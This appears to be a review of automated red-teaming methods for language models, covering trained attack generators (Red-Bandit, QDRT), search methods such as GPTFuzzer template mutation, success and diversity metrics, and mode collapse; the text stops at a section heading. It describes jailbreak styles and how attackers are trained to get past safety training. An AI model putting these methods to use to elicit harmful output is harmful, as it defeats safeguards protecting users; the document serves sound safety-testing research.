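# Selecting among trained attack generators at test time in language model red-teaming

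## Automated red-teaming and the choice among attackers

Automated red-teaming uses one language model to write prompts that test whether another will produce harmful output. The name comes from security work, where a red team plays the adversary so that defenders find weaknesses before a real adversary does. In a language model, a weakness is an input that gets the model to produce insults, a stranger's personal data or instructions for a crime, despite safety training against such output. Developers collect these inputs to repair the model. Some automated methods train several prompt-writing models, one for each way of framing a harmful request, and use a rule to choose among them during the test. Experiments have to establish how much the rule adds to what the prompt-writing models would achieve without it, and the answer depends partly on how one counts a success.

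People wrote red-teaming attacks before models did. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks that crowdworkers had written against Anthropic's models. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) puts the crowdworkers' pay at $60,000 or more, roughly $1.50 an attack. Developers can afford that once, but they change their models often, and the attacks that worked a year ago are a poor guide to what will work on the current model.

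In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a pretrained model write half a million questions from a one-line instruction. They then put the questions to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier marked 3.7% of the replies as offensive, which gave 18,444 failures without anyone writing a test question by hand. In a comparison set of human-written questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the machine-written ones. Perez and colleagues took this as a sign that the two approaches find different failures.

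### Goal, attacker, target and judge

Most automated set-ups share a four-part loop, which *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) sets out in compact notation. A goal g is the harmful behaviour that the test tries to elicit, such as an explanation of how to launder money. The attacker A, a language model, turns the goal into a prompt, p = A(g). The target M, the model under test, answers with y = M(p). A judge R scores the answer. The score goes back to the attacking side, which can use it to update the attacker's weights, choose which attacker writes next, or choose which old prompt to modify.

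The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or a general-purpose language model with grading instructions. It also needs a rule for what counts as a successful attack. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) counts an attack as successful if the target clearly tried to carry out the requested behaviour, even if it did so badly. Under this rule, a weak model that writes malware full of errors still fails the safety test, whereas a rule that required working malware would count the model as safe merely because it codes badly.

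Testers want variety as well as a high success rate because developers use the results to fix the model, and a thousand variants of one attack can help them fix only one weakness. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to refuse while one particular attack kept producing new prompts against it. The attack then succeeded 5.9% of the time against that model, compared with 31.8% against Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model. The training helped less against attacks of a different kind.

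Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the target. With white-box access, the tester has the target's weights and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to a prompt would alter the output. With grey-box access, the tester sees the probabilities that the target assigns to its words. With black-box access, the tester only sends prompts and reads replies, as does anyone who tests a commercial model from outside. A tester with black-box access can still use white-box access to an open model to optimise prompts and then try them on the closed target, which is called transfer.

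### Three designs

The simplest learned design has one trained attacker. Training usually means reinforcement learning, that is, trial and reward: the attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, the judge's score becomes the reward, and an update to the attacker's weights makes well-rewarded prompts more probable. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, give the standard objective as

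maximise E[ R(y) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

Here π is the attacker, π_ref is the model from which its training started, D_KL measures how far π has drifted from π_ref, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The penalty keeps the prompts close to natural language. Once the attacker has found one way to succeed, the objective does not reward it for finding another. In experiments by Perez and colleagues, the attacker with the weakest penalty drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. This narrowing is called mode collapse.

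A second design addresses mode collapse by training several attackers, or experts, each for one attack style such as role play, slang or an appeal to authority. During the test, a selection rule determines which expert writes the next prompt. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) uses ten such experts. Not every system with several attackers has a selection rule. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trains four attackers and divides eleven styles among them during training, to cover every style rather than to find the one that suits a given target.

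Training and storing ten complete language models would take a lot of compute and disk space. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns only a correction to it, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. With an inner dimension, or rank, of 8, B and A together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, take up about 354 gigabytes as adapters on one shared base model and 35 terabytes as full copies. A program can also swap adapters while the base model stays in memory, which makes it practical to change experts from one prompt to the next.

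Training-free search replaces the trained attacker with a general-purpose model that is instructed to write or rewrite prompts and whose weights never change. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) stores everything it learns about the target in an archive, a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles that holds up to one prompt per cell. At every step, a model rewrites a stored prompt to fit another cell, and the system sends the result to the target. A judge compares the target's reply with its reply to the cell's current prompt, and the system keeps the prompt that produced the more harmful reply.

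The designs therefore differ in when most of the work happens. A trained attacker takes a lot of work before the first test and little per prompt afterwards, while a search needs no advance work but many queries to each new target. Trained experts with a selection rule fall in between, because the experts are trained beforehand and only the choice among them has to be learned from the target's replies.

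### The selection problem

Choosing among attackers is worthwhile only if targets differ in their vulnerabilities, and there is fairly strong evidence that they do. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did poorly against at least one attack. Robustness differed a great deal between model families, but within a family they found no correlation between robustness and size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. A tester who has already examined another model from the target's family therefore has a useful hint, but has little evidence to use when the family is unfamiliar. However, these comparisons are between whole attack methods, so they do not show that targets differ as sharply in their vulnerability to different styles of attack written by the same kind of attacker.

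Each attempt requires a reply from the target and a verdict from the judge, which take time and usually money. This limits how many times the tester can try each expert to find the best one. With ten experts and ten attempts for each goal, trying every expert once uses up all the attempts, so a selection rule that started afresh with each goal would have no attempts left in which to use the results. The rule has to carry results over from one goal to the next.

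The gain from selecting among experts depends on how much their success rates differ. Suppose one expert succeeds in half of its attempts against a certain target and the other nine succeed in one attempt out of twenty. A tester who knew this would always use the best expert and succeed 50% of the time, while drawing an expert at random each time would give 9.5%. A selection rule starts near the lower figure and is meant to approach the higher one before the budget runs out. If all ten experts succeeded equally often, no rule could raise the success rate of a single attempt above that of a random draw.

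Statisticians call this kind of choice among attackers a multi-armed bandit problem, in which one repeatedly chooses among options and learns their payoffs only by trying them. Ziakas and colleagues use two standard bandit algorithms to select attackers.

### Where the goals come from

Two public collections supply most of the goals. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, AdvBench, a list of harmful behaviours written as instructions. Zou, Wang and colleagues give its length as 500, but later users, including Ziakas and colleagues, count 520. Ziakas and colleagues reserve a fifth of the list, 104 goals, for testing, so each goal changes the success rate by about one percentage point.

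HarmBench, the benchmark of Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 behaviours, 400 of them text and 110 involving an image. Comparisons of attackers often use only the 200 "standard" behaviours, which need no accompanying document or picture. HarmBench also specifies a classifier as the judge. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the classifier's agreement with human judgement as comparable to GPT-4's. HarmBench sets the length of the target's reply at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) because Mazeika and colleagues found that this setting could change the measured success rate by up to 30% under earlier, keyword-style judging.

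### Measures of success

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of goals for which the judge accepts an attack. Much depends on the number of attempts allowed. Let c(i, j) be 1 if attempt i at goal j succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let M be the number of goals. Then

ASR@k = (1/M) · Σⱼ max { c(1, j), …, c(k, j) }

The attack success rate ASR@k is the share of goals for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an attacker succeeds on one of four goals at the first attempt, and on three of the four within ten attempts, its ASR@1 is 25% and its ASR@10 is 75%.

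An attacker that fails on most attempts can still have a nearly perfect ASR@10, because extra attempts raise the success rate quickly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.3, all ten fail with probability 0.7^10, or about 0.03, so ASR@10 is about 97%.

The assumption that attempts are independent also matters. If every attempt instead succeeds on the same 30% of goals and fails on the rest, ASR@1 and ASR@10 are both 30%, because repetition adds no successes. Real targets presumably lie between these two cases, and ASR@1 alone does not show where.

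Studies also differ in what they call an attempt. Ziakas and colleagues count each new prompt as an attempt. In one experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues drew four replies to the same prompt and counted the prompt as successful if any reply was harmful. Mazeika and colleagues have the target always produce its most probable next token, so a given prompt always gets the same reply, and they define ASR as the share of test prompts that succeed. With one prompt for each goal, this equals ASR@1.

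### Measures of diversity and fluency

Self-BLEU, which Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Texygen*, measures repetition of wording. It builds on BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 for how many short word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU takes each text s in a collection S, scores it against all the others, and averages:

Self-BLEU(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ BLEU(s, S without s)

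"The red car stopped" and "the red car started" share two of their three word pairs, so a collection of such sentences would have a high Self-BLEU score, which means low diversity. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the collection's size, as *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) points out, and in practice researchers take shortcuts. Perez and colleagues, for instance, compare each question with a sample of 1,000 others and keep the highest match. Self-BLEU scores from different studies are therefore seldom directly comparable.

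Two prompts can share no words and still make the same request. Embeddings help with this. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text in such a way that texts of similar meaning point in similar directions. For two embeddings a and b the cosine distance is

1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The mean over all pairs of prompts is the diversity of the set. Hong and colleagues use both measures, Self-BLEU for form and embeddings for meaning.

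Wang and colleagues object that neither measure shows whether the attacks differ in style or in the kind of harm they elicit, which is what a tester wants to know. They instead count occupied cells in a grid of 14 risk categories by 11 attack styles. Coverage is the share of cells that are occupied, so 77 out of 154 gives 50%. A cell counts as occupied even if the prompt in it works badly. The QD-Score (QD for quality-diversity) accounts for this by adding up the harmfulness scores of the best prompt in each occupied cell, so three cells with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give 1.8. Both measures are older than their use on language models, and *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) applies them to test scenarios for robots.

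Normalised style entropy describes how evenly a selection rule spreads its choices. If the rule picks style i in a share pᵢ of its attempts and there are K styles, the usual formula, which Ziakas and colleagues leave implicit, is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln K

Equal use of all ten styles gives 1, constant use of one style gives 0, and an even split between two of the ten gives 0.30. Ziakas and colleagues treat low values as better because a rule that has found a weak spot should concentrate on it, but a tester who wants a varied set of failures for retraining would prefer high values.

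Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and researchers use it as a stand-in for fluency. For a prompt of n tokens it is

exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens) )

If a model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the prompt's perplexity is 4. Low perplexity suggests ordinary prose, and attacks in ordinary prose are closer to what users might type than the strings of odd characters that some gradient-based methods produce. The probabilities come from the scoring model, so a prompt with low perplexity under one model can have much higher perplexity under another.

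## Training experiments: how separate attack generators are made, and why one is not enough

Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that an attacker trained only to succeed ends up repeating itself. Experiments from 2026 measure how much variety such an attacker loses, and when. Most of them use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Red-Bandit also uses to train its experts.

### What GRPO rewards

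With GRPO, the attacker writes a group of prompts for the same goal, and each prompt earns a reward rᵢ from the judge, for instance 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The training program then computes an advantage for each prompt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update makes prompts with a positive advantage more probable and prompts with a negative one less probable. In a group of 16 with a single success, the success has an advantage of 3.9 and each failure −0.26. With four successes, each success has an advantage of 1.7. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. Earlier methods needed a second model to estimate how much reward to expect, but GRPO uses the group's average instead.

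The advantage in GRPO does not depend on how much the prompts differ from one another, so sixteen near-copies of a prompt that works nine times in ten get a higher total reward than sixteen different prompts of which half work. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train attackers against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Training raised the 14-billion-parameter attacker's single-message success rate on HarmBench from 33% to 79.5%, but the attackers settled on a narrow set of framings as training went on.

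Removing a model's refusals is a poor substitute for training it to write attacks that work. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested models that no longer refuse harmful requests but have not been trained to attack. One of these, a modified Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded on 14% of the HarmBench goals.

### How much variety one attacker loses

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce and measure the narrowing. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, both open models. The attacker's reward depended only on success. The target also trained, updating once for every two attacker updates. After each attacker update, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 AdvBench goals held out of training.

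Tava's measure is Attack Diversity Retention, or ADR. Let d_b(u) be the mean cosine distance between the embeddings of all pairs of prompts for goal b after u updates. Then

ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

A value of 1 means the attacker's prompts are as varied as they were before training, and 0.75 means a quarter of that variety has been lost. The measure compares only prompts for the same goal, so differences between goals cannot make a repetitive attacker look varied.

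| Run | ADR after 24 updates | ADR matched for prompt length | ASR@1 before training | ASR@1 after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% | 77% |

In all three runs, the attacker lost more than a third of its variety while its success against the original, untrained target rose steeply. The loss came late, and ADR did not fall below 0.75 in any run until the tenth update or later. In run 1, ADR first rose to 1.41 and stayed above 1 for eight updates, and in run 2 it reached 1.66 after the second update. A tester who checked only the first few updates could have concluded that training increases an attacker's variety.

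Part of the loss reflects prompt length. The attacks grew to as much as twice their original length during training, and longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings regardless of content. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, ADR was about 0.7. The uncertainty intervals reach above 0.75 but stay below 1, so some loss remains after the correction. Tava also decided when to stop after looking at interim results, which makes the intervals somewhat too narrow. The three runs agree closely, but they share the same 26 goals and one embedding model.

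Tava also automatically sorted the successful attacks into seven strategy families. Hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, accounted for 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. In run 3, the final mix was fairly even, with four families at between 17% and 32%, but ADR still fell to 0.63. An attacker can therefore keep using several styles but lose variety within them. Giving each style its own expert prevents one style from crowding out the rest, but does not by itself stop an expert from writing the same role play every time.

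### Where the narrowing starts

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that the narrowing occurred even with a fixed target. The experiment tested whether a target that trains alongside the attacker causes the narrowing by learning to refuse some attacks, which leaves fewer that work. ADR fell faster with the fixed target, to 0.50 after 12 updates, compared with 0.89 when the target trained too. After 24 updates, the values were 0.52 and 0.55, respectively. In a third run, halving the attacker's learning rate also slowed the narrowing but did not prevent it, and ADR was 0.71 after 24 updates.

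This matters for red-teaming because testers usually train an attacker against a fixed model, which is the condition in which variety disappeared soonest.

The records of individual updates suggest that the success reward makes the attacker's prompts more alike. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, the successful prompts were more alike than the full set of valid prompts. A prompt that resembled an earlier success also succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than one that resembled an earlier failure. Probably, some framings work better from the start, and the reward makes the attacker more likely to use them, so the next batch contains more of them. By the end of the run in which the target also trained, more than 80% of the attacker's prompts opened with the same four words.

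Tava rightly presents this as an association. Each condition had only one run, and two runs with identical settings differed by 0.16 in ADR after two updates. Tava also did not change the reward, which would have been the direct test. I expect most alternative explanations to fit the fixed-target result poorly, but a single run is not enough to establish the cause.

### Rewards for being different

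The obvious remedy is to add variety to the reward, and researchers tried this well before 2026. In 2024, Beutel and colleagues, at OpenAI, had an attacker write a series of prompts for one goal and rewarded each prompt both for succeeding and for differing from the earlier ones. An attacker could earn such a reward by changing the topic while keeping the same trick. To prevent this, they removed from each embedding the directions that encode the goals and compared what was left, which they treated as style:

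R_div = 1 − max_t sim( style(p_t), style(p_T) )

where p_T is the newest prompt, p_t runs over the earlier prompts in the series, and sim is cosine similarity. They multiplied this term by the reward for success, so that an attacker could not make up for harmless prompts by making them unusual. They also penalised length, because an attacker can look more diverse by adding arbitrary text.

Against GPT-4 Turbo, an attacker trained for success alone succeeded in 96% of attempts, with a style diversity of 0.05. An untrained attacker given one example succeeded in 1% of attempts, with a style diversity of 0.67. The attacker with the style reward fell between the two, with 79% success and a style diversity of 0.48.

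Those success rates come from a moderation classifier, which flags a harmful reply even if it is unrelated to the goal. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether replies met the goal, the success rate for the attackers trained on series of prompts was 3%. These attackers had learned varied ways to elicit harmful text from the target, but their prompts were largely no longer aimed at the goals they were given.

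Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two newer techniques that keep the attacker's choice of the next token from becoming too predictable. One improved variety slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept token choice varied but left the dominant strategy in place, which is unsurprising because an attacker can word the same strategy in many ways. They suggest, but did not test, rewarding new strategies directly or training the attacker on several different instructions.

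*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) varied the instructions given to its attacker, a Qwen3-8B model trained with GRPO. Each instruction named a concrete instance of the goal and a way to disguise it. Training raised the attacker's success rate from 33.89% to 85% on the kinds of goal it was trained on, and from 20.87% to 29.35% on new kinds. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the new kinds.

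The fall from 85% to 29.35% overstates how badly the skill carried over, because the judges differed. A language model with a list of questions graded attempts at the familiar goals, while pattern-matching detectors from garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner, graded attempts at the new ones. It is fairer to compare each result with the untrained model's, and by that measure training multiplied success by 2.5 on familiar goals and by 1.4 on new ones.

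Padmakumar and colleagues found that, even with varied instructions, reinforcement learning did not automatically improve diversity. Successful attacks by the untrained model were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied. Adding a reward for diversity increased both variety and success on new goals in one configuration. In another, which had been the best without the extra reward, training collapsed and the attacker became nearly useless.

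A single attacker can therefore keep some variety, but the methods for doing so require a lot of resources or are unreliable. With several attackers, a single reward does not have to balance variety against success, because each attacker can specialise while the collection stays broad.

### One expert for each style

Red-Bandit takes its ten attack styles from Rainbow Teaming. Five change the wording of a request by using slang, technical terms, misspellings, word play or uncommon dialects. Three change its setting by asking the target to play a character (role play), posing a hypothetical, or placing the request in a historical scenario. The last two pressure the target. In authority manipulation, the user poses as someone entitled to an answer, and emotional manipulation appeals to sympathy or guilt.

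For each style, Ziakas and colleagues train a separate LoRA adapter on one shared base model, Mistral-7B. They chose this model because it has had little safety training and its weights are public. The adapters have rank 8 and modify only the attention layers. Mistral-7B's dimensions imply about 6.8 million weights per adapter, roughly a thousandth of the base model. Each expert, meaning the base model with one adapter, receives an instruction containing a goal and the name of its style, and writes eight prompts in response.

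The training method is a variant of GRPO. If p₁ to p_G are the prompts that an expert writes for one instruction and R is the reward, the advantage is

Aᵢ = R(pᵢ) − (1/G) · Σⱼ R(pⱼ)

This leaves out the division by σ. Suppose that one prompt in a group of eight earns a reward. Its advantage is 0.875, whereas standard GRPO would give it 2.6. The standard version gives extra weight to goals on which nearly every prompt fails or nearly every prompt succeeds, and the variant removes that bias. The loss is

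L = −E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

where ρ is the probability of the prompt under the updated expert divided by its probability before the update. Clipping limits the size of each step. Once a good prompt has become more probable by a factor of 1 + ε, making it more probable still brings no further gain in that update.

Ziakas and colleagues drop the usual penalty for drifting from the base model to save computation. That penalty is one of the few terms in the standard objective that work against collapse. They train for only one pass through the data at a low learning rate, which probably limits the drift.

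They argue that separate experts scale better than one attacker for all styles. Adding a style requires only one new adapter and leaves the existing experts unchanged, and all the experts can train in parallel on different machines. They acknowledge that total computation still grows with the number of styles. They also argue that a single attacker would need longer training to learn all ten styles without collapsing into a few. That is plausible given the results on single attackers, but they did not train one for comparison. They also do not report how varied each expert's prompts are for a given goal. This matters because ten experts that had each collapsed would give a tester only about ten attacks per goal, so it would be useful to report ADR or a similar measure for each expert.

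### Rewarding the prompt instead of the reply

Red-Bandit is unusual in training its experts without querying the target model. An expert earns a reward of 1 if Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labels its prompt unsafe, and 0 if it labels the prompt safe. Because training doesn't depend on the target, testers can use the same ten experts on every model they test.

The drawback is that a prompt can look unsafe without working on the target. The goals are themselves harmful requests, so an expert that repeated its goal in plain words would probably get the full reward, even though a well-trained target would refuse. The reward may also discourage well-disguised prompts, because a prompt that Llama Guard doesn't flag gets no reward, even though it might also have got past the target.

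The reward has no term for style either. Only the instruction specifies slang or a historical scenario, and an expert that drifts from its style loses no reward as long as Llama Guard still flags the prompt. The reward also doesn't measure whether the prompt pursues the right goal. The ten examples that Ziakas and colleagues publish, all for the goal of software that makes cars crash, suggest that both kinds of drift occur. The hypothetical and role-play prompts both cast the target as a hired cybersecurity expert, and the historical prompt asks about controlling machines at a distance without mentioning cars or crashes. These examples were chosen for illustration, so they don't show how common the drift is.

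Ziakas and colleagues compared their reward with two alternatives, one that scored the target's reply and a hybrid that weighted the prompt and reply equally. They tested the attacker trained with each reward on 200 HarmBench goals, with up to 20 attempts per goal.

| Reward | ASR@20, Llama 3.1 8B | ASR@20, Qwen3 8B | Self-BLEU | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 56.0% | 82.0% | 0.673 | 24 hours |
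| Reply | 46.0% | 76.0% | 0.693 | 42 hours |
| Hybrid | 58.5% | 77.5% | 0.684 | 40 hours |

The prompt reward saves a lot of time because it doesn't require running the target during training. The differences in success are less certain. On Llama, the gap of 2.5 percentage points between the prompt and hybrid rewards is five goals out of 200, and each reward had only one training run. The Self-BLEU scores are also close. A cautious reading is that the prompt reward did about as well as the alternatives in little more than half the training time.

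The comparison did not use the ten experts, so it is harder to say what it implies for them. Ziakas and colleagues trained a single generator based on Llama 3.1 8B, and before any reinforcement learning they fine-tuned it on 80,000 attack prompts from an extended version of HarmBench. The prompts partly overlap with the test goals. Ziakas and colleagues point out that the overlap is the same for all three rewards, so it should not favour one of them. But the fine-tuning could still hide differences between the rewards, because a generator that has already learned from 80,000 attacks may write good ones under almost any reward. Without a result for the fine-tuned generator alone, one cannot tell how much any reward added. The experts in Red-Bandit did not have this fine-tuning by default, so they depend more on the reward.

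### Four attackers for eleven styles

Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming (QDRT) includes in its reward what Red-Bandit leaves out. It is named after quality-diversity search, a family of methods that look for the best solution of each kind instead of the single best one. In QDRT, the kinds are the cells of a 14-by-11 grid, which Wang and colleagues also use to measure coverage. The grid's 11 styles are Red-Bandit's ten plus the straightforward request, which has no disguise.

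The attackers are four copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each with its own LoRA adapter. At every step an attacker receives a risk category c and a style s and writes a prompt p, to which the target replies with y. The reward is

r(c, s, p) = E[ P(c | p, y) · P(s | p) · h(p, y) ]

Here h is the probability that Llama Guard assigns to the reply being unsafe, P(c | p, y) is the probability that the harm belongs to the requested category, and P(s | p) is the probability that the prompt is in the requested style, as judged by a language model. If h is 0.9, the category probability is 0.8 and the style probability is 0.9, the reward is 0.65. If the attacker uses a different style and the style probability drops to 0.1, the reward falls to 0.07, even though the reply is just as harmful. An attacker therefore can't earn high rewards by using the same style whatever style is requested.

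Wang and colleagues combine this reward with GFlowNets, a training method that also counters collapse. A GFlowNet learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so a prompt with half the reward of the best one is still half as likely to be written. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, pushes an attacker towards the prompts with the highest reward.

Each attacker is responsible for only some of the styles. The program first divides the styles at random, then reassigns them every 400 steps. The attackers take turns, each getting the unassigned style it currently writes in most often, until every style is assigned. With four attackers and eleven styles, three attackers get three styles and one gets two. The program assigns styles by how often an attacker writes in them, not by how well those prompts work.

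The fourth component is a replay buffer, an archive of earlier prompts that the attackers learn from again. It has a separate compartment for each of the 154 combinations of category and style. When a compartment is full, a new prompt replaces the least harmful one there, but only if the new prompt is more harmful. About half of the training steps use stored prompts. The archive compares prompts only within a compartment, so a successful prompt in a rare combination stays available even if other compartments hold hundreds of more harmful ones.

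### What the grid results show

Wang and colleagues compared QDRT with two ways of training a single attacker, GFlowNets and REINFORCE (a basic form of reinforcement learning). They also included Rainbow Teaming and its extension Ruby Teaming, which adds a memory of earlier successful attacks. The table gives the QD-Score, out of a maximum of 154, with coverage in brackets. The last two rows show a single attacker after fine-tuning on example attacks, before any reinforcement learning.

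| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDRT | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |
| GFlowNets | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
| REINFORCE | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5 (58%) | 74.8 (82%) | 64.6 (54%) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| Fine-tuning with category and style | 64.0 (75%) | 66.3 (83%) | 101.1 (82%) |
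| Fine-tuning without them | 52.2 (60%) | 51.9 (69%) | 80.0 (73%) |

QDRT leads on every target, and its lead over the other trained attackers and the two search methods is statistically significant over five runs. The advantage comes almost entirely from filling many more cells, with prompts that are about as harmful on average. The average harmfulness of the prompts, calculated as the QD-Score divided by the number of occupied cells, is about 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for GFlowNets on Llama, 0.62 and 0.67 on Gemma, and 0.86 and 0.82 on Qwen. Filling more cells is still an achievement, since the cells that other methods leave empty are presumably the difficult ones.

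The table also contains further evidence of mode collapse. Training the attacker in the bottom row with REINFORCE raised its QD-Score on all three targets but lowered its coverage, for example from 69% to 58% on Gemma. Training for success made the prompts more harmful but reduced the number of different kinds, much as in Tava's experiments, which used a different measure, different models and a different training method.

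GPT-4.1 labels the style of each prompt. QDRT's attackers train on such labels and the competing attackers do not, so QDRT's attackers could have learned GPT-4.1's quirks. Wang and colleagues therefore had a second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, relabel the styles of the finished prompts. QDRT's scores fell to 96.2, 91.9 and 117.4, and those of GFlowNets fell to 71.7, 73.7 and 91.8. The gap remained about as wide, so GPT-4.1's quirks do not explain it. The harmfulness scores in this test still came from Llama Guard, which also supplied the training reward. The absolute numbers also depend on which styles the grid distinguishes.

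### Several attackers or one attacker with instructions

QDRT differs from a single GFlowNet attacker in several ways, so its better results do not show that several attackers are needed. Wang and colleagues added QDRT's components in stages in a smaller experiment with three weaker targets. Several attackers with the ordinary GFlowNet reward did better than one, which is reasonable evidence that having several helps even when none has an assigned style. Adding the archive improved the results, and rewarding the requested category and style improved them again. The full system, with its revised division of styles, did best.

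No experiment runs the opposite test, which would train one attacker with the archive and the full reward and ask it for all eleven styles. The closest results compare different numbers of attackers against Gemma 2 9B. Two attackers had a QD-Score of 91.3, four had 93.9 and eight had 99.6, with coverage between 96% and 98%. Changing how often the program reassigns styles moved the four-attacker score by a similar amount, between 87.3 and 93.9. Going from two attackers to four made little difference by comparison, and two scored far higher than the single GFlowNet attacker, which had 77.0. One attacker trained with the same reward as the multi-attacker systems might have scored nearly as high as they did.

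The results for the fine-tuned attackers also suggest that conditioning on style provides much of the breadth that one might credit to having several attackers. Telling a single attacker which category and style to write raised its coverage by 9 to 15 percentage points without any reinforcement learning. Its coverage reached 75%, 83% and 82%, at least matching the GFlowNet attacker, which had trained for thousands more steps without such instructions. Its prompts were less harmful than the GFlowNet attacker's on Llama and Gemma, so reinforcement learning still had a benefit.

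The published experiments on Red-Bandit and QDRT don't establish whether several attackers work better than one. Red-Bandit was not compared with a single expert trained on all ten styles, and QDRT was not compared with a single attacker trained with its full reward. Using several attackers can still shorten training, because they can train in parallel. Wang and colleagues report about 48 hours of training for QDRT, which has four attackers, and about 112 hours for each single-attacker method. The shorter training time does not mean that QDRT needs less computation.

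QDRT has no selection rule at test time, so it cannot use a new target's replies to choose the next attacker. Its training reward depends on the target's replies, so its attackers adapt to one particular model, and a tester with a different model has to retrain them or reuse the old prompts. Reuse can work, since the prompts that QDRT's attackers wrote for Gemma 2 9B also covered more of the grid than those of the competing methods on five larger models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat. Red-Bandit's experts are trained without any target model, so it can adapt to a target only by choosing among them during the test.

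## Training-free methods: template mutation, refinement and archive search

Red-Bandit adapts to a target by choosing among its experts, whereas training-free methods adapt by changing the prompts. The best-known training-free methods date from 2023 and early 2024, and their success rates were measured on models from that time.

### Template mutation

Fuzzing is automated software testing that feeds a program altered inputs and keeps those that cause a crash or new behaviour. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models. Its inputs are templates, texts that set a scene and leave a gap for a harmful question. A template can take any question, so a tester can reuse it for a whole list of goals.

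The search begins with a pool of 77 templates that people had written. Each round has five steps:

1. A selection rule picks one template, the seed, from the pool.
2. ChatGPT rewrites the seed with one of five mutation operators.
3. The program puts a question into the new template and sends the result to the target.
4. A judge labels the reply a success or a failure.
5. A successful template joins the pool, and the program discards an unsuccessful one.

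The five operators generate a new template in the same style, merge two templates, add text, shorten the template, or rephrase it. The judge is RoBERTa, a small language model that Yu and colleagues fine-tuned on replies they labelled by hand. It matched their labels on 96% of 1,540 held-out replies, compared with 92% for GPT-4, and took 37 seconds while GPT-4 took nearly an hour and a half. Speed matters because a long search can produce tens of thousands of replies.

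Yu and colleagues tested the 77 original templates on Llama 2 7B chat and found 46 questions out of 100 on which every template failed. They then allowed GPTFuzzer up to 500 queries for each of those questions. Starting from the five best templates, it succeeded on all 46 and needed 22 queries on average. Starting only from templates that had never worked on this model, it succeeded on 21 and needed an average of 359. Much of the method's efficiency therefore comes from the human-written templates it starts with. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that the new templates often share expressions and structures with the old ones.

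In a second experiment, GPTFuzzer tried every new template on all 100 questions, with a budget of 50,000 queries, enough for 500 templates. The best one worked on 60% of the questions, compared with 20% for the best human-written template. The 60% is the result for the best of about 500 templates rather than for a first attempt, so it is not an ASR@1. It is also somewhat inflated, because the experiment used the same questions to find the template and to score it. A further experiment avoided this problem by testing five templates on 100 new questions. At least one of the five worked on more than 90% of the questions for Claude 2 and more than 60% for GPT-4.

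### A bandit that selects texts

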